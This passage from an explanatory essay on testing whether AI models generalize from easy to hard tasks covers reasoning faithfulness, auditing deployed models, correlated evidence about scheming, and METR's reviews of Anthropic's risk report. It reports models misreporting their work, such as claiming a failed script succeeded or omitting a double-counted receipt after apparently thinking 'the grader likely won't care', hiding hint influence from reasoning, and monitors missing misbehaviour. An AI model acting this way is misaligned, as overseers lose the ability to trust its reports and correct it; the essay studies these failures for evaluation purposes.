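| Guessing rate | Share of its easy answers that are wrong | Share of its hard answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 86% | 18% | 67% |
| 36% | 8% | 46% |

A user who has learned from easy questions that the first model is usually right will be misled on the hard ones. The guessing rate may change with difficulty, so a tester should measure it at each level.

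### Reading the model's reasoning

Most current models write out reasoning before they answer, and a tester can sometimes catch a shortcut by reading it. Owen and Bye found statements in two models' reasoning that the models' repeated training runs would inflate the score. This check works only if the written reasoning includes what led to the answer.

In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a note that a professor favoured one option. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, so faithful reasoning would mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. These rates were lower on a harder set of science questions than on an easier set, by a relative 44% for Claude and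 32% for DeepSeek-R1. A tester who measured disclosure only on the easier questions would therefore have trusted the reasoning too much on the harder ones.

Later results are mixed. OpenAI found that a monitoring model got much more information from an agent's reasoning than from its actions alone, and usually got more when the reasoning was longer. But in one set of health questions, the prompt included the patient's own diagnosis. GPT-5.5 was wary of the diagnosis in its reasoning and didn't cite it as evidence, yet including it made the model more likely to give it as the answer.

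OpenAI also tested whether models can deliberately control their reasoning, for example by avoiding certain words when told to. GPT-5.5 succeeded only 0.2% of the time when the reasoning was 50,000 characters long. This suggests that the model would struggle to deliberately disguise long reasoning, but a model can leave out what influenced it without trying to hide anything.

The UK AI Security Institute had models continue a session in which an AI agent had begun to undermine safety research, then checked for mismatches between the models' reasoning and output. Anthropic's card for Opus 5 lists mismatch rates of 1.6% for Opus 5, 5.4% for Opus 4.8 and 15.6% for Mythos 5. Anthropic released Mythos 5 only weeks before Opus 5, so a tester can't assume that a result for one model holds for the next.

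Anthropic also used a tool that translates a model's activations into short descriptions. An early version of Opus 5 was auditing expenses and noticed that two overlapping rules would count one receipt twice. It wrote in its reasoning that it would include both charges and note the overlap. The tool's description of its activations at that point was "the grader likely won't care", although nobody had mentioned a grader. The final report gave the double-counted total without a note. The tool's descriptions may be inaccurate, and the researchers picked this case from sessions that monitors had already flagged. But the missing note is visible without the tool, and anyone who read only the reasoning would have expected the report to include it.

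A shortcut that appears in a model's written reasoning is therefore strong evidence that the model took it, but the absence of one is only weak evidence that the model behaved well. Testers can repeat the hint experiment on their own easy and hard questions to find out how much the written reasoning leaves out.

### Recording what happens in use

For each task, a developer should log how hard it is and how easily someone could check the result. The developer might measure difficulty by the time a skilled person would need, and rate checkability on three levels: a program can check the result, an expert can check it in an hour, or experts would disagree about it. Both ratings should be assigned before the model starts, because a task may look easier after the model reports success.

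The developer then has an expert audit a random sample by reading the logs, redoing parts of the work and comparing them with the model's report. Auditing only the cases that a monitoring model flags would miss problems that nobody anticipated. OpenAI estimated how serious this gap is by removing one kind of misbehaviour at a time from its monitor's instructions. Of the cases that the monitor had rated at level 3, 95% still reached at least level 2, but fewer than half reached level 3. The company's reviewers mainly read cases at level 3 or above, so they would have missed more than half of these cases.

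A simple random sample would contain few hard cases, so the developer should sample each kind of task separately. In this invented example, the auditors read 100 reports of each kind in March and again in September.

| | Easy to check | Hard to check | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| March: share of tasks | 90% | 10% | 100% |
| March: reports that overstate the result | 2% | 30% | 4.8% |
| September: share of tasks | 60% | 40% | 100% |
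| September: reports that overstate the result | 1% | 25% | 10.6% |

The model did no worse on either kind of task, but the overall rate more than doubled because users gave it more work that was hard to check. A developer who saw only the last column might think the model had gotten worse. But users face more false reports than before, so the developer still has a problem.

For some tasks, it becomes clear only later whether the model's work was correct, for example when another team repeats an experiment or engineers have to replace code that passed review. The developer should keep the model's original report and the auditors' verdict, then return to the whole sample on fixed dates, because waiting for complaints would miss errors that nobody noticed. Comparing the verdicts with the outcomes shows how often the auditors accepted wrong work. Tasks whose outcomes come quickly may be easier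 than the rest, so the developer should also report how many tasks are still unresolved.

Old logs can also help predict how a new model will behave. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes replaying past ChatGPT conversations and having the new model write the last reply. When OpenAI tried this with GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5's own conversations, the estimated rates of disallowed content were typically within a factor of 1.2 of the real ones. But the logs contain only tasks that people were willing to give the old model, and people will give a more capable model harder ones.

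### Lack of skill or misleading conduct

When an audit finds a false report, the developer needs to know why the model gave it. Training may teach a missing skill, but misleading conduct may get harder to catch as the model improves. Greenblatt suspects that models are improving faster at making work look good than at doing it well.

The log may show that the model had seen the problem. In one of Greenblatt's examples, an AI ran a script to set up new machines, received errors showing that it had failed, and reported that the job was done. When he asked later, the AI knew about the failure. A model that misread the errors or never ran the script would have made a different mistake.

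If the log is unclear, the tester can ask the model in the same session whether it completed all the instructions. Greenblatt usually got an immediate "no" when it hadn't. But the question may lead the model to notice the problem for the first time, or hint that something is wrong. The tester should therefore also ask it about work it did complete, and count how often it reports faults that don't exist.

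Another option is to rerun the task with a plain instruction to report anything unfinished. An instruction can't supply a missing skill, so if the reports become accurate, the model was already able to write accurate ones. Opus 4.7's fall from 45% to 12.5% is evidence of this kind. If nothing changes, the model may lack the skill, or it may have the skill and not use it.

The direction of the errors in a model's reports on its own work is also informative. If the model simply misjudged its work, it would sometimes report failure when it had succeeded. Suppose a model makes 20 wrong reports, and 18 of them make the work look better than it was. If errors in either direction were equally likely, 18 or more would favour the model in about one in 5,000 such samples. The tester should count only statements that could have been wrong either way, because leaving out a problem always makes the work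 look better. A lopsided split means that users should discount the model's reports of success, but it doesn't prove intent, since training may have made the model sincerely overconfident.

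## Deciding how far to rely on the results

After running these tests, a developer may have an SGR, a false-acceptance rate, a log of failed attacks and several months of audits. Each bears on a different claim, so averaging them into one score would make no sense. Relying on easy-to-hard generalization usually means making several of these claims at once, and a good result on one can't make up for a bad result on another.

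### The claims a developer is making

| Claim | Test that bears on it | Result that should stop the developer |
|---|---|---|
| The target cases are hard only in ways that the other tests covered | A written list of how they differ from the easy cases | A kind of difficulty that no test included |
| Easy labels help on hard cases | Three copies compared on hard cases with known answers | The easy-trained copy does no better than the untrained one |
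| Training picked up truth itself | Matched cases in which a suspect feature and the truth disagree | Accuracy collapses when they disagree |
| The method finds the truth when the model would otherwise answer falsely | Planted mistakes | The method repeats the mistake |
| Opponents can't cheaply find cases where the model fails | A search by a trained attacker or a skilled person | The search succeeds on a budget that a real opponent has |
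| People catch enough of the remaining errors | Wrong answers mixed in with right ones | Judges accept more wrong answers as training goes on |
| Skill on gradable work carries over to open-ended work | Specialists' grades on similar work | Scores on the training proxy rise and the grades don't |
| The model behaves in use as it did in testing | Random audits of each kind of task | More false reports on work that is hard to check |

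Some tasks need fewer claims. If a program checks every answer, for instance, it doesn't matter how many errors people would miss.

When a plan needs all eight claims to hold, small doubts about each one add up. If a developer is 95% sure of each claim and the claims fail independently, the chance that all eight hold is $0.95^8$, or about 66%. That chance could be as high as 95% if the claims always fail together, or as low as 60% if no two ever fail together.

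How much doubt is acceptable depends on the cost of a mistake. If acting on a right answer gains $B$ and acting on a wrong one loses $C$, relying on the model pays on average only when its error rate is below

$$\frac{B}{B+C}$$

If a success gains $100 and a failure loses $10,000, the highest acceptable failure rate is about 1%. By the $3/n$ rule, 300 random hard cases without a failure would support a rate below that limit. If a failure loses $1 billion, the limit falls to one in ten million, and the developer would need 30 million such cases. No one can run that test, so a decision with stakes this high has to rest on several kinds of evidence combined.

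### Why many passing tests may add up to little

Bowkis and colleagues imagine that an AI system has written ten papers, each with evidence that its successor is not scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden objective. Suppose each paper has a 20% chance of being misleading, in the sense that it would look reassuring even if the successor were scheming. If the papers are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is

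$$0.2^{10} \approx 0.0000001$$

or about one in ten million. The case looks nearly conclusive.

Suppose all ten papers rest on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and all ten mislead if it is. The chance that all ten mislead is then at least 5%, about 500,000 times higher than if the papers were independent, even though each paper still has a 20% chance of misleading. Even a hundred papers that share the assumption would not bring the chance that they all mislead below 5%. Adding one study that doesn't depend on the assumption, and also has a 20% chance of misleading, would lower it to about 1%.

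A reader who starts out thinking that scheming is as likely as not, and who expects every paper to be reassuring if there is no scheming, should still put the chance of scheming at almost 5% after all ten papers turn out to be reassuring. Treating the papers as independent would lower that estimate to about one in ten million.

Bowkis and colleagues describe three sources of shared error. Copies of one model have the same weights and training data, and models trained against the same reward model pick up its biases. Human reviewers tend to miss the same things. Studies can also share a method or a theory, such as the idea that an AI assistant behaves like a character it learned in pretraining.

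Some of these links are easy to spot, as when two papers use the same technique to read a model's activations. Others don't show up when a tester compares the studies two at a time. Suppose studies A and B each mislead half the time, independently, and study C misleads exactly when A and B are both misleading or both sound. Any two of the three are independent, but all three mislead together a quarter of the time, twice as often as three fully independent studies would.

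Different papers' results can also suddenly become unreliable for the same reason. If a new model learned to influence its own training, the results of every paper that had ruled this out would fail at once.

Three-copy comparisons, matched cases, planted mistakes and tests of judges all use hard cases whose answers somebody knows. Relying on any of them means assuming that a model behaves in much the same way on cases whose answers nobody knows, and running more of these tests doesn't check that assumption. Delayed outcomes are among the few results that depend less on it, because nobody could have graded those cases when the model answered them.

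A tester can look for assumptions that several results share by recording for each result who supplied the answers, which model wrote the questions, how large the tested model was, and whether it could have recognised the test. The tester then supposes that one of these was a problem and crosses out every result it would affect. If no results remain, the developer should be no more confident in the conclusion than in the assumption that this was not a problem, leaving aside whatever they believed before testing.

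Bowkis and colleagues propose several ways to combine linked evidence. One, borrowed from the safety engineering of other systems, is to map the links in a Bayes net, where each claim's probability depends on the claims it rests on. The network can include only links that somebody thought of. Another is to use fewer studies, which simplifies the links, but then the conclusion depends heavily on who picks the studies.

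A third proposal is to have an AI agent write a few new studies that capture what a large collection found. A second agent reads only the new studies and tries to predict the conclusions of the originals, and the score is how well it does. This leaves people with less to check, but if the original studies share a mistake, a faithful condensation will contain it too. The method therefore makes a hidden assumption easier to notice but doesn't remove it. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest an exercise in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them with an agent's help.

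### How METR judged Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) tries to combine evidence of this kind. It argues that Anthropic's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that conflict with what their developers intend. One of the argument's eight claims is that severe misalignment that is present across many situations and unknown to Anthropic is "very unlikely".

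Four lines of evidence support that claim. Experience with earlier models and tests of the finished models each suggest that such misalignment is unlikely. Experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment and a review of how Anthropic trained these models each suggest that it is somewhat unlikely. None of the four supports "very unlikely" by itself, so the conclusion depends on how independent they are. Anthropic notes in the report's limitations that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If they do, the tests and the experience with earlier models could both be misleading for the same reason.

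In October, METR published an outside review of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk from Anthropic's models as of July was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

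They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples they had read in the internal version, but which were missing from the public one, led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it redacted nothing and METR did not change its conclusions.

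METR had reached a similar verdict a year earlier in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low, partly because of the models' limited capabilities, but doubted that Anthropic's tests would reveal some kinds of misaligned reasoning.

The case for relying on a model because it can't yet do much harm weakens as models improve. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), based on much more non-public data, again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. A developer who relies on a model for this reason should write down the level of ability at which the reason stops applying, and measure the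 model against it.

### What to do when a test fails

A failed test is better than a misleading pass. Bowkis and colleagues worry less about researchers who know they can't make a model safe than about those who wrongly believe they have. A developer who knows that training on easy examples isn't enough has several options, depending on the task.

The most direct test is to pay specialists to label some hard questions. Suppose, as before, that the usual checker labels 1,000 easy questions correctly but is wrong on 30% of hard ones. If specialists label 20 hard questions chosen at random, the chance that the checker is wrong on at least one of them is more than 99.9%, so the new labels will almost certainly distinguish a truthful model from one that gives the answers the checker believes.

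Using the hard examples for training is more difficult. If the checker disagrees with only six of the 1,020 labels, a model that imitates the checker still matches the other 1,014. The developer may have to give the hard examples extra weight, and should keep others back for testing. This option requires someone who knows the answers, so it isn't available for unsolved problems. It may also be too expensive if each label takes a specialist several days.

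Developers can also raise the difficulty in small steps, training on one level and checking the next. Kordi et al. found that transfer was best between neighbouring levels, which supports this approach. The plan for automated safety research that Bowkis and colleagues examine takes the same approach, with each AI agent helping to assess a slightly more capable successor. But an unnoticed error at one step carries over to the next. If each of ten steps has an independent 5% chance of such an error, the chance of at least one is about 40%. Small steps also help only while someone can check each level. Beyond that point, developers can't tell whether the model is still on track.

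If a task is too large to judge as a whole, splitting it may help. The parts don't have to be easy, as long as people can judge each one more reliably than the whole. But a mistake on one part could still invalidate the overall judgment. For example, assessing whether a new model is scheming might involve deciding how far the results of an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model apply to the new one.

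Putting the parts back together is also hard, because existing protocols such as debate have no good way to combine probabilities that depend on one another. Splitting a task therefore works better for a long program made of separate functions than for a strategy whose quality depends on how its parts fit together. Where experts still disagree about a part, Bowkis and colleagues suggest choosing better judges, having them discuss it in a structured way, and having agents point out their own important decisions, but they expect these measures to fall short.

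If a model can abstain, a developer can use it for easier questions and send the rest to people. Suppose a model would get 60 of 100 hard questions right if it answered them all, but it declines the 40 about which it is least confident. If 30 of those 40 answers would have been wrong, it gets 50 of the remaining 60 right, or 83%. If its confidence is unrelated to correctness, it will decline about 24 right answers and 16 wrong ones, and its accuracy will stay at about 60%. Canavan and colleagues found methods that were about as confident on political opinions as on arithmetic, so a developer has to check, on hard cases with known answers, whether higher confidence goes with more correct answers. Abstaining also does little about a model that has learned to be convincing, and it doesn't help if nobody can handle the questions the model declines.

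When a task's outcome becomes known only later, as with forecasts or repairs, a developer can keep training the model on real cases as the outcomes arrive. But mistakes accumulate in the meantime. If a model does 1,000 tasks a month with a 5% error rate and each outcome takes six months to arrive, about 300 mistakes are in use before the first correction. The developer can't use this option when outcomes never become clear, and shouldn't use it when the first serious mistake would be irreversible.

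The last option is to confine the model to work that someone can check. Sometimes the developer can still get much of the value by asking for a different kind of output. A model that can't be trusted to say whether a program is correct might still write a proof of correctness that a proof checker can verify, although a person has to confirm that it proves the right property. Of the six options, this restriction gives the strongest assurance but gives up the most, because it rules out research strategy and most other open-ended work. A developer can always adopt it in principle, but may find it hard to keep to if competitors accept unchecked work.

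### Whether people will be able to rely on it later

Researchers who agree about the current evidence still disagree about where it is heading. Jan Leike, who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, has argued that alignment, or getting AI systems to do what people intend, is not solved but looks increasingly solvable. He points to evidence that models are becoming better behaved, including automated audits, interpretability tools, investigations by researchers and daily use by millions of people. Researchers have had to push models hard to make them misaligned, and more training on human feedback has then removed the misalignment.

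His plan also depends less on generalization than it may seem to. He wants to build an AI researcher about as good as human ones, which developers can train on data from human researchers doing the same work. That AI researcher would then work out how to align more capable systems. If the plan works, developers would not have to rely on training that generalizes all the way from easy cases to superhuman ones.

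Leike concedes that one of the biggest weak points in his argument is getting models to do better on fuzzy tasks, where he says there has been little progress. He thinks most small judgement calls in research don't matter much, and that people will keep reviewing the important results for some time, which gives them a chance to correct errors that all copies of a model share.

Bowkis and colleagues are less hopeful about that review. Agents produce research quickly, which pressures reviewers to hurry, and a mistake they miss may become apparent only after release. Leike's argument is strongest for errors that people recognise once they look, and much weaker for errors that most experts share.

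Evan Hubinger, also an alignment researcher at Anthropic, agrees that current models are fairly well aligned, but considers overseeing systems beyond human ability the unsolved part of the problem. People can still read most of what today's models do and tell whether it is acceptable. We would expect success under those conditions whether aligning more capable systems turns out to be easy or hard, so it is weak evidence about which to expect. Leike's evidence from daily use has the same limit, since users mostly notice failures that humans can recognize.

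The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes the central difficulty as "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers can train and test a model only where misbehaviour would do limited harm, but they need it to behave well the first time it could do catastrophic harm. This is harder than the usual easy-to-hard problem, where they can often survive some errors and fix them.

Carlsmith proposes studying generalization as a behavioural science. Researchers would train models in many ways, predict how each will act in situations it hasn't met, check the predictions where mistakes are safe, and improve their theories. They would not need a full account of a model's inner workings, just as psychologists can predict behaviour without mapping every neuron. If the predictions became reliable across many kinds of change, that would be some reason to trust them across the change that nobody can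 test safely. A gap would remain between the tested situations and the untestable one, which differs from them in at least that respect.

Early attempts at such predictions are modest. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026), Liu, Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned four open models, with roughly 7 to 32 billion parameters, to follow one value at a time, such as those in Anthropic's published principles for Claude. They then measured how this changed the models' behaviour on other values, using 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. If a model acted on a value in 60% of the relevant scenarios before training on another value and in 70% afterwards, it scored 0.25, because it closed a quarter of the remaining gap. A fall from 60% to 45% would score −0.25, because the rate fell by a quarter.

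The researchers then tried to predict these scores before any training. Comparing written descriptions of the values gave a rank correlation of 0.05 with the real results, barely better than guessing. Comparing the model's activations as it wrote responses for and against each value raised the correlation to about 0.45. The highest correlation such a prediction could have reached was about 0.89.

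These experiments varied the value a model learned, not the difficulty of the cases, so they don't directly measure easy-to-hard generalization. They do suggest that how alike two tasks sound is a very poor guide to whether training on one will carry over to the other, and that measurements inside the model can improve the prediction. A correlation of 0.45, which still leaves many predictions wrong, may be good enough for choosing the next experiment but is far too low for a decision where any mistake is unacceptable.
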